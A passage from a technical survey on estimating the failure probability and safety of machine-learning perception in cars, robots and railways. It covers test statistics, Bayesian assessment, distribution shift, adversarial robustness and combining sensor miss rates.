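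*MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) estimates how much difference this makes for a whole vehicle. For each of three speed ranges, it multiplies the share of driving time by the probability of a potentially dangerous traffic situation:

0.234 × 0.308 + 0.640 × 0.176 + 0.126 × 0.115 ≈ 0.199

Only about a fifth of severe perception errors can therefore lead to vehicle failure. If the vehicle is allowed to fail 10⁻⁷ times per hour, its perception can make about 5 × 10⁻⁷ severe errors per hour. The calculation assumes that errors are equally likely at all speeds, which is reasonable only while the sensors' range exceeds the car's braking distance, which grows with speed. The calculation also assumes that errors and dangerous situations are independent, although a crowded junction may make both more likely.

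Risk-aware measures are easy to update when developers retrain a model, because the hazards, the frequency of each situation and the number of misses that leads to a crash mostly stay the same. Salay and colleagues point out that the developer only has to measure the new model's error rates and can then recalculate the rest automatically. A change to the tracking program or the brakes would take more work, because it could change how many misses lead to a crash.

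For the airport signs, a small change in the alert rule shifts the balance between misses and false alarms considerably. Suppose the network misses a sign in 10% of images that contain one and wrongly reports a sign in 10% of images that do not. If errors are independent, changing the number of detections needed for an alert from 6 to 5 has these effects:

| Detections needed out of 12 | Probability of missing a sign | Probability of a false alarm |
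|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.3 × 10⁻³ |

The system misses about one-fifteenth as many signs but raises eight times as many false alarms. Pilots who often receive false alerts may start to ignore them.

Pai's fault tree includes both kinds of error, but the calculation allocates the learned component's whole budget to misses. Pai acknowledges that the requirements are too optimistic until they also cover false detections. Werling and colleagues set a safety requirement for unnecessary braking separate from the one for avoiding collisions. The developer then has to find a detection threshold at which the model meets both limits on the same test data. If no such threshold exists, the system needs a better model, another sensor or a narrower operational design domain.

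## Estimating the failure probability from tests and operation

A limit on a model's miss rate is useful only if someone can show that the model meets it. The simplest evidence is a long run of demands (occasions when the safety function has to act) without a failure.

### Demands without a failure

Suppose a safety function fails on each demand with the same probability p, whatever happened on earlier demands. The probability that it gets through n demands without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the PFD is below p, an engineer needs enough failure-free demands to satisfy

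(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

For a PFD of 10⁻² and 95% confidence, n is 299, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05.

| Claimed PFD | Failure-free demands, 95% confidence | Failure-free demands, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| below 10⁻² | 299 | 459 |
| below 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| below 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Showing that the probability of failure per demand is below p takes about 3/p failure-free demands for 95% confidence and 4.6/p for 99%. For a function in continuous use, if dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of T hours without one is e^(−λT). Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ therefore takes about 3/λ hours without a dangerous failure.

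Showing that the warehouse robot meets its target of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour therefore takes 120 million failure-free hours, or 30,000 years of work for one robot. If people usually step aside and few contacts cause serious injury, the target is 40 times looser, and 3 million failure-free hours are enough. A fleet of 750 robots would accumulate that many operating hours in a year.

A confidence of 95% means that a function with a PFD of p or worse would pass the test at most 5% of the time. The calculation does not show that the claim has a better than 19-in-20 chance of being true, although *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes the confidence that way. If a supplier submits 100 functions that all just miss the target, about five will pass, and all five claims will be false.

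If a function fails once in 299 demands, the engineer can still claim a failure probability of about 1.6%, compared with 1% if it had not failed. To claim 1% after one failure, the engineer needs 473 demands in total. For hourly rates, the factor of 3 rises to 4.7 after one failure and 6.3 after two. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* gives the general formula for the required time, χ²/(2λ), where λ is the claimed failure rate and χ² is taken from the chi-squared distribution with 2f + 2 degrees of freedom for f failures.

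The engineer has to set the length of the test in advance. If they plan 299 demands and extend the test to 473 only when one of them fails, a function with a PFD of exactly 1% has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

### Hours for each SIL

Braband and Schäbe considered whether a record of failure-free operation could replace the laborious analysis of an AI model. They give a minimum of 3 × 10⁶ hours for SIL 1 and 3 × 10⁸ hours for SIL 4, and conclude that such records are hard to accumulate in practice. The two figures are inconsistent, because SIL 4 is 1,000 times stricter than SIL 1 but requires only 100 times as many hours. SIL 1 allows up to 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, for which the simple rule gives 3 × 10⁵ hours. Their earlier paper (Schäbe and Braband, *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, 2015) uses that lower figure.

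The likely explanation is that each SIL covers a band of failure rates, and published tables use different ends of it. Ladkin and Littlewood use the upper limit of the band. An annex to IEC 61508 uses the lower limit, as the table reprinted by Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, shows. At 95% confidence, the figures are:

| SIL | Hours to show a rate below the upper limit | Hours to show a rate below the lower limit | Braband and Schäbe |
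|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10⁵ | 3 × 10⁶ | 3 × 10⁶ |
| 2 | 3 × 10⁶ | 3 × 10⁷ | – |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁷ | 3 × 10⁸ | – |
| 4 | 3 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10⁹ | 3 × 10⁸ |

Braband and Schäbe's SIL 1 figure matches the strict column and their SIL 4 figure the lenient one. (The reprinted annex has an error of its own. For SIL 1 it lists fewer hours at 99% confidence than at 95%, which is impossible.)

Analog Devices suggests that the strict column exists because a component is only part of a safety function and might be allowed only a tenth of the function's failure budget. By contrast, ISO 26262 requires only 70% confidence, which reduces the hours needed to demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour from 30 million to 12 million. For an AI safety function, an assessor can avoid choosing between the columns by using the limit derived for the model itself.

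A system can also start failing after a long record without failures. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. Schäbe and Braband estimate that the machines had completed about 50,000 treatments before the first overdose. By the rule of 3/n, that record supports a claim of a rate below 6 overdoses per 100,000 treatments. On the same rough estimates, six overdoses occurred in the next 50,000 treatments, twice that rate. One of the faults appeared only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds, and operators needed practice to type that fast.

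### Rates too low for any test

In 1993, two papers argued that no feasible test could confirm the failure rates that aviation demands. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a 10-hour flight, which gives a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours. A single copy would run for over a million years, on average, before it failed. If 10,000 copies were tested in parallel, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to occur.

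Fixing bugs until a program meets the aviation target could take far too long. Butler and Finelli estimated the time by extrapolating from an experiment in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug was removed to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but the last of those bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, the time needed to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

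The result depends on how often the system receives an input. Butler and Finelli assumed ten inputs a second, as in flight control. Engineers could test a system to the same target in 16 days if it receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test. Computers can also run a frozen neural network on recorded images faster than real time. At 100 encounters a second, the 15 million encounters needed for the robot's looser limit would take less than two days. It would be harder to record 15 million separate encounters with people and establish the right answer for each.

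Littlewood and Strigini (1993) accepted in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that good design might achieve such low failure rates. They argued that nobody would know whether it had until the product had been in use for a very long time, and they did not expect better statistics to change this.

The argument is decisive for a rate of 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, but many AI safety functions have less strict targets, especially when another device provides part of the protection. Werling and colleagues use the term "Approval Trap" for the attempt to prove a whole car safe through test driving alone. In their example, three sensors vote on whether a pedestrian is present. Testing each sensor in 1,000 encounters supports the same failure probability as about 100,000 successful stops by the complete system, but only if the sensors fail independently.

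### Bayesian estimation

In Bayesian estimation, an assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what is known about the PFD before the test. The test results turn it into a posterior, which gives the probability that a claim is true. A uniform prior treats every PFD between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n successes and no failures, the posterior density is

(n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ

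and its average is 1/(n + 2). This is where the 1 in 1,002 for Werling and colleagues' faultless sensor comes from. With r failures among n demands, the average is (r + 1)/(n + 2).

Under this prior, the probability that the PFD is below 10⁻² reaches 95% after 298 failure-free demands, one fewer than in the ordinary test. The uniform prior is still a strong assumption, despite this agreement. Before any test, it gives only a 1-in-10,000 chance that the PFD is below 10⁻⁴, even for a function that a careful team has spent years developing. An assessor can reach almost any conclusion by choosing a more favourable curve, and few people can justify the curve's whole shape.

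### The worst prior that fits the evidence

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, rather than a full prior distribution. The method then finds the prior least favourable to the claim among those that fit these beliefs.

Suppose an assessor has studied how a team developed and checked a person detector and is 90% sure that its PFD is at most 10⁻⁴. The claim to be shown is weaker, a PFD of at most 10⁻³. The least favourable prior puts the 90% at exactly 10⁻⁴, the worst value that this belief allows. It puts the other 10% just above 10⁻³, where the claim is false but long runs of success are still fairly likely. After n demands without failure, the confidence in the claim is at least

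0.9 × (1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ ÷ [0.9 × (1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ + 0.1 × (1 − 10⁻³)ⁿ]

An assessor who starts out 90% sure reaches 95% confidence after 830 demands. The ordinary test, which uses no prior belief, takes 2,995, so the prior reduces the testing by more than two-thirds. An assessor who starts out only 50% sure needs 3,270 demands, more than the ordinary test. The method is conservative about everything the assessor has left open, but it takes the 90% as given.

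If the detector fails once, the confidence falls to zero, and later successes cannot restore it. This is because the belief allows a PFD of zero. The least favourable prior then puts the 90% probability at zero, and a single failure rules that value out. The assessor therefore has to add to the belief that the detector is not perfect, for example that its PFD is at least 10⁻⁶, which is easy to defend for a neural network. With this lower bound, one failure raises the total number of demands needed from 830 to about 7,700.

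Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solved the problem for any number of such beliefs and any number of failures. The assessor divides the possible PFDs into intervals and assigns a probability to each. They proved that the worst prior puts each interval's probability on a single value, so a computer only has to find a few numbers instead of searching all possible priors.

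They compared their method with a uniform prior. The claim was a 99% probability that the software would handle the next 46 demands correctly. For the conservative calculation, they kept only the uniform prior's probabilities for a PFD below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and a second boundary, and above that boundary. They used three values for the second boundary, between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, which gave the ranges below.

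| Failures observed | Total demands, uniform prior | Total demands, worst prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 39,294 to 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 to 62,567 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 to 86,230 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 to 256,362 |

The conservative assessor needs about nine times as many demands when there are no failures, and five to seven times as many when there are some. The difference shows how much the figure of 4,602 depends on the exact shape of the uniform prior near zero, and there is usually no evidence for that shape. The comparison also starts from very pessimistic beliefs, since a uniform prior makes a PFD above 10⁻⁴ almost certain. An assessor with good evidence about how the system was developed could need far less testing, as in the person detector example.

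### When the log does not record the type of failure

A monitor in an automated car can fail by braking for no reason or by not braking when it should. Operators sometimes know how many failures occurred but not which kind each one was. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) calculated how much this missing information affects a safety assessment.

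Recording the type can be difficult. The monitor was wrong if it lets the car continue and the car hits something. But if it brakes and nothing happens, engineers have to use simulation to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise.

In their scenario, an assessor is 90% sure that the monitor gives a wrong answer in at most about 10⁻¹⁰ of its decisions, and wants 95% confidence in a somewhat weaker bound. As long as no failure occurs, the type makes no difference. Then the monitor fails once, after roughly 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions, and the assessor has to work out how many further correct decisions would restore the lost confidence:

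- **Type unknown:** around 10¹⁰ decisions.
- **Type known, with a minimum probability of 10⁻¹⁵ for each type of error:** about 10¹³ decisions.
- **Type known, with a minimum only for all errors together:** no finite number is enough.

The assessor with better data needs more evidence for the same reason as in the case of the detector with a possible PFD of zero. If the assessor thinks the monitor might be a good one whose only errors are false alarms, one observed miss rules out that possibility and leaves only the bad monitors. An assessor with an incomplete log cannot see this and regains confidence too easily. Salako and Muhammad propose working through every possible combination of types and using the lowest confidence.

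At ten decisions a second, 10¹³ decisions take about 280 million hours of driving. Salako and Muhammad chose the targets for illustration and did not derive them from the risk of a crash. Their bound also adds the two kinds of error together, while a safety requirement usually limits them separately. Whatever the exact numbers, an operator who wants to use fleet data as evidence should record the type of each failure from the start.

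### Carrying evidence across an update

After a failure, developers usually fix the software and may want to restart the test from zero. Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997, as Salako and Muhammad recount, that it is more cautious to keep counting and assume that the fix changed nothing. For the claim about 46 future demands, restarting requires another 4,602 successes, so the whole test takes at most 9,204 demands, even if the failure came on the last demand of the first attempt. Continuing the count with the failure included requires 9,229 demands in total.

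This is still too optimistic if the change made the software worse, which can easily happen when developers retrain a model. Discarding all earlier evidence after each update is safe but wasteful, and a manufacturer that updates its model every month would never collect enough.

Some of the research summarised in Salako and Muhammad's 2026 study allows an assessor to use the old version's record, given a stated degree of confidence that the new version is an improvement. Other work also accounts for the possibility that the software has no faults, and finds that the old version's record is most useful when there is little data from the new one. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini propose releasing a vehicle in stages, so that each period of safe operation justifies a slightly larger fleet in the next.

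In a simple version of the first approach, suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the old detector's PFD is at most 10⁻⁴, and 90% sure that the new detector is no worse. The chance that either belief is wrong is at most 11%, so the assessor can be at least 89% sure that the new detector's PFD is at most 10⁻⁴. By the earlier formula, about 950 failure-free demands then give 95% confidence in a PFD of at most 10⁻³. Without the evidence from the old detector, the new one would need 2,995.

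The estimate depends on the 90% figure. The developer could support it, for example, by running both versions on the same recorded encounters and counting the people that the old version detected but the new one misses.

### Tests that resemble one another

All these calculations assume that demands are independent. In Pai's example, twelve images of the same airport sign violated this assumption, and long periods of operation can violate it too. For example, if a robot works through a week of cloudy weather, its thousandth success adds little evidence beyond the first hundred.

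Salako and Zhao analysed such tests in 2023 and 2024 with a model in which the result of one demand can affect the next. According to Salako and Muhammad, even small departures from independence can have a large effect on the conclusion. In an example from the 2026 study, the assessor has some doubt about independence and sees no failures. As failure-free demands accumulate, confidence in the claim rises at first, as it should, but then falls and eventually approaches zero.

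This counterintuitive result arises because a very long run of successes could come from a good monitor, or from a poor one that has so far met only easy conditions. The longer the run, the better the second explanation can fit. Tests in different buildings, seasons and lighting can distinguish between the two explanations in a way that more hours in the same conditions cannot. An assessor should therefore ask how many separate situations a test contained, as well as how many hours it lasted.

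### The dispute over failure probabilities for software

Daniels and Tudor reject most of these calculations for ordinary software because the calculations require every run to have the same probability of success. One of their counterexamples is a program that counts its own runs and fails when the counter overflows. It works 65,535 times and is then certain to fail on the next run. By the rule of 3/n, the 65,535 successes would support a failure probability below 5 in 100,000. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a fault and then fails on 29 February 2020. Running a million copies for an hour each would not reveal either problem.

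Daniels and Tudor prefer to judge software by how it was developed, which is the approach of DO-178C, the aviation industry's software guideline. They point out that after nearly 30 years, and with some 27,000 jets in service, no airliner had been destroyed in passenger service because software developed under the guideline's previous edition failed to meet its requirements. In the accidents where software played a part, such as those of the Boeing 737 MAX, the requirements themselves were wrong. Daniels and Tudor would therefore put the effort into writing better requirements and proving mathematically that the code meets them.

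Defenders of failure probabilities reply that the randomness comes from which inputs the program receives, and Schäbe and Braband support this with a theorem. If a program has many faults, each triggered rarely and independently by outside events, and the conditions of use do not change, its failures together follow a Poisson process, the standard model for random events at a constant rate. The leap-year program does not meet these conditions, because the date triggers its fault on a fixed schedule.

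Engineers also need an estimate of the failure probability to make decisions. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that quantification matters for showing that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, and that developers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Ashmore accepts that quantification will not be practical in every case. Daniels and Tudor also infer future safety from past operation when they cite the aviation record, although that record concerns a development process rather than a single program.

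The case for assigning a failure probability is stronger for a trained model than for ordinary software. Daniels and Tudor allow that the assumption may hold for a simple interlock that keeps no memory between runs. A frozen network that examines one image at a time also keeps no memory, although the tracking program that uses its output usually does. Their alternative, proving the software against complete requirements, is also hard to apply, because nobody can write complete requirements for what a person looks like in an image. Dong and colleagues therefore express their reliability claims as the probability of misclassifying a random input. But this probability describes a model in a particular setting, so Daniels and Tudor's warning that settings change unnoticed still applies.

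### Test data that differ from real use

In the hall with little glare, the warehouse robot's model misses 0.02% of people. It has a 55% chance of passing a test of 2,995 encounters without a miss, and the resulting claim that it misses less than 0.1% of people is true for that hall. In the hall with west-facing doors, the same model misses 0.21% of people, about twice the limit certified in the first hall, and nobody could detect this from the statistics in the test report. If the engineers tested in the second hall, the model would have only a 0.2% chance of passing.

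Engineers who know about the glare can recalculate, but the old test helps them little because only about 15 of its 2,995 encounters took place in glare. Fifteen successes show, at 95% confidence, only that the miss rate in glare is below 18%. Since 10% of the second hall's encounters take place in glare, misses in glare alone could bring the overall miss rate to 1.8%, which is 18 times the claimed rate. A test of 2,995 encounters in the second hall would include about 300 in glare, so the engineers need about 285 more encounters in glare and no more in ordinary light. The model misses 1 person in 50 in glare, so it would probably miss several people in the added encounters, and the claim would fail.

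Past operation is an even worse guide to the failure probability when nobody knows what has changed. Schäbe and Braband discuss the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, which reused a navigation unit from Ariane 4. The new rocket's horizontal speed rose faster, a number became too large for the software to convert, and both the main unit and its backup shut down. Even if the unit worked on all 116 flights of the older rocket, as they assume, that record would only support the claim that its failure probability was below about 2.5% per flight on the old flight path, and would not support any claim about the new one.

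Ladkin and Littlewood mention a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite positioning. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. Ladkin and Littlewood also require that engineers detect every failure during the test. This is hard to meet for a person detector, because most people the robot misses will step aside and nobody will report the miss. If only half of the misses are logged, a record with no failures supports a claim only half as strong.

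They insist that future inputs must have the same distribution as the recorded ones, "not merely similar; but identical". This is stricter than necessary for a modest target. If at most one encounter in 100,000 is of a kind that the test did not cover, the failure probability can rise by at most 10⁻⁵, even if the model fails in every such encounter. That hardly matters for a claim of 10⁻³. But the robot's limit is 5 × 10⁻⁹ per encounter, so one unfamiliar encounter in 100 million could cause twice the permitted number of misses.

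## Allowing for small input changes and deliberate attack

A model may classify one image correctly and fail on another that a person can't tell apart from it, so accuracy on a set of test images doesn't show how the model will handle slightly altered versions of them. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network classified 94.85% of the test photographs correctly. When the researchers made small random changes to the pixels, it still gave the right answer 97.64% of the time. But when a program searched for small changes that would cause an error, the network got none of the photographs right.

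### Robustness and correctness near an input

A model is robust around an input if it gives the same answer for every other input within a chosen distance. For images, distance is usually measured as the largest change to any single pixel, so a distance of 0.03 allows every pixel to become brighter or darker by up to 3% of its range. Probabilistic robustness is the share of inputs within the distance that receive the same answer. If one in a billion of these inputs receives a different answer, the model is not robust under the first definition, although its probabilistic robustness is almost 100%.

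A robust model can still be useless, as with Dong and colleagues' example of a classifier that answers "dog" to every image. Safety requires the correct label throughout the neighbourhood, a stricter property that they call astuteness.

To check astuteness, engineers need the correct labels of images that nobody has labelled. Earlier research found that images with different true labels in real image datasets are at least 2r apart, where r is three to seven times the distance used in most robustness tests. Engineers can therefore assume that an image within r of a labelled photograph of a person also shows a person.

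### Adding up the cells

Dong and colleagues use this assumption to estimate how often a model will be wrong in use. Their method extends one by Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, and has four steps:

1. Divide the input space into cells so small that all inputs in a cell have the same true label.
2. Estimate from recorded inputs how often use falls in each cell. A standard technique replaces each recorded input with a small smooth hump and adds up the humps.
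3. Run the model on random inputs from each cell to estimate the share that it misclassifies.
4. Multiply the two numbers for each cell and add the products.

Suppose a very simple detector has only three cells:

| Cell | Share of use | Share misclassified | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.0001 | 0.00007 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.0005 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| Total | 1.00 | – | 0.00257 |

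The detector is wrong on about one input in 390, and more than three-quarters of its errors come from cell C. A plain average of the three error shares would be 0.014, over five times too high, because it gives cell C the same weight as cell A, which is more common.

Both factors are estimates, so the total is uncertain too. If the standard error is 0.01 for cell C's share of use and 0.005 for its error share, the total has a standard error of about 0.0005 and a 97.5% upper bound of 0.0035. The calculation assumes that all the estimates are independent, which cannot strictly be true because the shares of use must add up to 1. Dong and colleagues admit that the assumption is hard to justify.

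### Results on artificial data and images

Dong and colleagues first tried the method on datasets of points in a square, where the points could represent red and green signal lights. One of these datasets came from a challenge set by Siemens Mobility. They then used two image collections, MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's photographs. For each collection, they also tested a network that had undergone adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs with small changes chosen to make it fail.

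| Data and training | Test error | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Points, Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Points, sparse data | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Points, dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% |
| Digits, ordinary training | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| Digits, adversarial training | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| Photographs, ordinary training | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| Photographs, adversarial training | 16.28% | 9.7% |

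The low estimates for the points are suspect. The method assumes that the data represent real use, and if they do, the test error already estimates the same probability. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference between their estimates and the test error to the networks' robustness. A more likely cause is that they label each cell that contains no data with the model's own most frequent answer there. If the model gets an entire empty cell wrong, the method therefore counts it as entirely right. Sparse data leave more cells empty, and the gap is nearly tenfold for the sparse data but only 1.5-fold for the dense data.

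The published upper bounds also look too low. For the Siemens data, Dong and colleagues give an estimate of 0.004891 and a variance of 0.000004. These figures give a 97.5% upper bound of about 0.0088, but the published bound is 0.004899. They seem to have used the variance where their formula requires its square root, unless the column labelled "variance" contains standard errors.

Images have far too many cells to examine them all. Each image from the underwater vehicle whose hazards the team analysed consists of 196,608 numbers, so splitting the range of each number in half would already produce 2¹⁹⁶⁶⁰⁸ cells. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each image to a few numbers (eight for the vehicle) and estimate how often each part of this smaller space occurs in use. They then examine a random sample of cells around recorded images, which leaves out situations that nobody has recorded.

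The sampling may also count frequency twice. Common images already appear more often among the recordings, and the method then gives them extra weight for being common. In the three-cell example, this would reduce the result from 0.00257 to about 0.0005. Double counting could help explain why the estimate for the digits is only a fiftieth of the test error.

The result for the photographs depends heavily on the size of the cells. With changes of up to 3% per pixel, Zhang and colleagues' ordinary network misclassified 2.4% of the altered copies of photographs it had classified correctly. With changes of up to 10%, the distance Dong and colleagues used, it misclassified 38%. Dong and colleagues based this distance on the spacing of the dataset, but a real camera may produce much less noise. Zhao (2025) argues in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* that the distance should come from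 the system's specification.

In the simulated underwater vehicle, adversarial training lowered the estimated failure probability, but average precision, a detection score from 0 to 1, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. On a real ground vehicle that recognises five kinds of traffic sign, the score fell from 0.99 to 0.80, and to 0.52 for one-way signs. Dong and colleagues conclude that a loss this large can make the model less reliable overall. They could check their method more directly on a medical decision tool with only 11 inputs. The method's estimate agreed with one from 100,000 random samples.

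Later work has mainly improved the third step. Zhao lists more efficient ways of estimating rare misclassifications, and methods that rotate or shift an image instead of adding noise to its pixels. Zhao still considers a complete case study, from small input changes to the safety of a whole system, an open problem.

### Chance and intent

Zhang and colleagues compared 13 training methods on 229 networks. Three of their CIFAR-10 results show how differently a network can respond to random changes and to deliberate ones:

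| Training | Correct on unchanged images | Still correct after random changes of up to 3% | Correct under the strongest attack test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 0% |
| With random noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 83.83% | 99.63% | 46.34% |

Training with random noise made the network more resistant to noise but did not protect it against attack. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves resistance to random changes "for free", but the third column counts only images that the network classified correctly before the change. Multiplying the second and third columns gives the share of all randomly changed images that each network classifies correctly, which is 92.6%, 93.3% and 83.5%. The adversarially trained network is therefore the worst of the three in ordinary use with such small disturbances, though it becomes the best when the random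 changes reach 10%.

The detector with three cells is wrong on one input in 390, but an attacker who can choose the input will pick one that the detector gets wrong, so it will fail every time. A PFD measured in ordinary operation therefore cannot support a claim about safety under attack. If attacks on the warehouse robot always succeeded, one attack per 200 million encounters would use up its whole limit of 5 × 10⁻⁹ misses per encounter.

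### How assessments deal with attack

Engineers can include attacks in the search for hazards. The draft third edition of IEC 61508, on BSI's website, requires them to consider "malevolent and unauthorised actions" in the hazard and risk analysis. If a cybersecurity assessment finds a reasonably foreseeable threat, they must protect the safety function against it throughout development and use. The draft leaves the security measures to other standards, such as IEC 62443. STPA, a method of searching for unsafe control actions, has an extension called STPA-Sec, in which engineers also look for ways an attacker could cause each one. *SAMD* (2026) presents a tool that helps analysts list such attack scenarios for medical devices that use AI.

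Engineers can also try to prove that no change within a given distance alters the model's answer. Such a proof covers both accidents and attacks, because it does not depend on how often each change occurs. But proofs are hard to obtain. Dong and colleagues ran a verification tool on one image for each of four networks, and it could not prove any of them robust. For one digit-recognition network, they estimated that about 6 in 10¹⁹ of the inputs near the image were misclassified. That proportion is negligible in ordinary use, but an attacker might still find one of those inputs.

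Robustness test scores are weaker evidence than proofs, and they can mislead. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that they are averages and give no information about the images that are easiest to attack. They also depend on how the tester measures the size of a change to the input. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten networks with several measures, and robustness was on average 23.5 percentage points lower under the least favourable measure than under the usual one.

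Limiting access to the inputs makes attacks harder, whatever the model's weaknesses. A company can secure the connection between the camera and the controller, control who may add to the training data, and keep strangers out of the warehouse. These measures cannot fully protect a camera, because it records whatever is in front of it, and a car on a public road is far less protected than a robot in a locked hall.

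Assessors usually judge how much effort the remaining possible attacks would take instead of estimating their frequency. According to *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023), the car cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 lists five factors: time, expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity and equipment. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) gives a points scale from another standard, ISO/IEC 18045. An attack that takes between one and six months scores 10 points for time, and needing an expert adds 6. If the other factors add nothing, the total of 16 counts as moderate effort. The assessor then uses a matrix to combine the ease of the attack with the severity of its effects into a risk value from 1 to 5. The matrix has the same weaknesses as other risk matrices.

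The score can also fall suddenly. If the expert publishes the method and an amateur can repeat the attack in a day, the total drops from 16 to 0. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) notes that assessors of smart cards rate creating an attack separately from repeating it, but that ISO/SAE 21434 does not. It also cites Schröder and Breier, who conclude that the effort of attacking machine-learning models in automated driving cannot be expressed as a single value.

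### Whether to give attacks a probability

Some people object to assigning probabilities to attacks because an attack depends on someone's will and circumstances, which cannot be predicted from engineering data. Supporters treat probability as a degree of belief, which does not require a record of past attacks. They want a number to weigh the cost of protection against the expected loss. Such a number can help a company set its security budget, but engineers should not add it to a measured PFD, because attackers' interest can change suddenly even if the model and its surroundings stay the same.

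For railways, Europe's Rail's *SP SEC Initial Risk Assessment* (2026) leaves likelihood out of its first step and rates the worst impact of a successful attack. *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* (Braband, 2017) aims to separate security requirements and certification from those for safety as far as possible.

In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) study a network that finds the track in camera images for a driverless regional train. They require tests for noise, poor light, dust and bad weather, but exclude deliberate attacks because the project's risk analysis rated their likelihood as "negligibly small". They give no figure for this likelihood, and they also doubt the benefit of testing for attacks. Experts in safety, AI and railways must approve this argument. It would be stronger with an explanation of why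 an attack is so unlikely when the train runs in an open environment, and a list of the events that would trigger a new review.

### A joint assessment of a car's camera system

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) assesses safety and security together for camera perception in cars with Level 3 automation or above. It starts from one description of the system and examines five weaknesses of neural networks. For each weakness, it derives an ASIL from severity, exposure and controllability, and separately rates the impact and feasibility of attacks that exploit that weakness.

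The safety and security ratings can differ. Implausible outputs, such as a pedestrian floating in the air, have a relatively low safety impact because the driver may be able to regain control. Pavlitska and colleagues consider them more serious for security because an attacker could provoke them deliberately. For a lack of robustness, they rate the driver's ability to prevent harm at the worst level, C3, and the security risk as high.

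Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement, not based on incident data or a panel of experts. In some ratings, they also judge a deliberate attack by how often the same input would occur by chance. For example, they rate the feasibility of confusing the network with an unfamiliar object as only medium because such inputs are rare. Rarity makes an accident less likely, but it doesn't stop an attacker from putting a rare object in front of the car at any time.

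## Calculating the risk of the whole system

A risk acceptance criterion applies to a whole system, so an assessor has to combine the error rates of its sensors, models and brakes into one figure. BMW did this for Personal Pilot L3, its eyes-off system for motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Werling and colleagues describe the framework that supported the system's development and regulatory approval. They simplified the figures in their examples to make the method clear, so none of the results below is the actual risk of BMW's car.

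### Three sensors and a vote

In the first example, a car has a camera, a lidar and a radar for detecting pedestrians, and it brakes if at least two of them detect one. In 1,000 representative encounters, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 people respectively. The Bayesian formula (r + 1)/(n + 2), where r is the number of misses and n is the number of encounters, gives miss probabilities of p₁ = 1/1,002, p₂ = 2/1,002 and p₃ = 3/1,002.

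The car fails to brake if two or three sensors miss the same person. If the misses are independent, sensors 1 and 2 both miss with probability p₁p₂, and the same holds for the other pairs. Adding the three products counts a triple miss three times, so the formula subtracts it twice:

p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃

The first three terms add up to (2 + 3 + 6)/1,002², or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, and the last is too small to matter, so the system misses about one pedestrian in 91,000.

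Engineers could also test the finished car as a black box, recording only whether it stopped. To reach the same estimate, they would need about 91,000 encounters without a failure, since 1/(n + 2) must equal 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. That is roughly 100 times as many as they need when testing the sensors separately. Separate tests take less data because single misses are common enough to measure, and engineers can multiply the sensors' miss rates to get the probability of a double miss.

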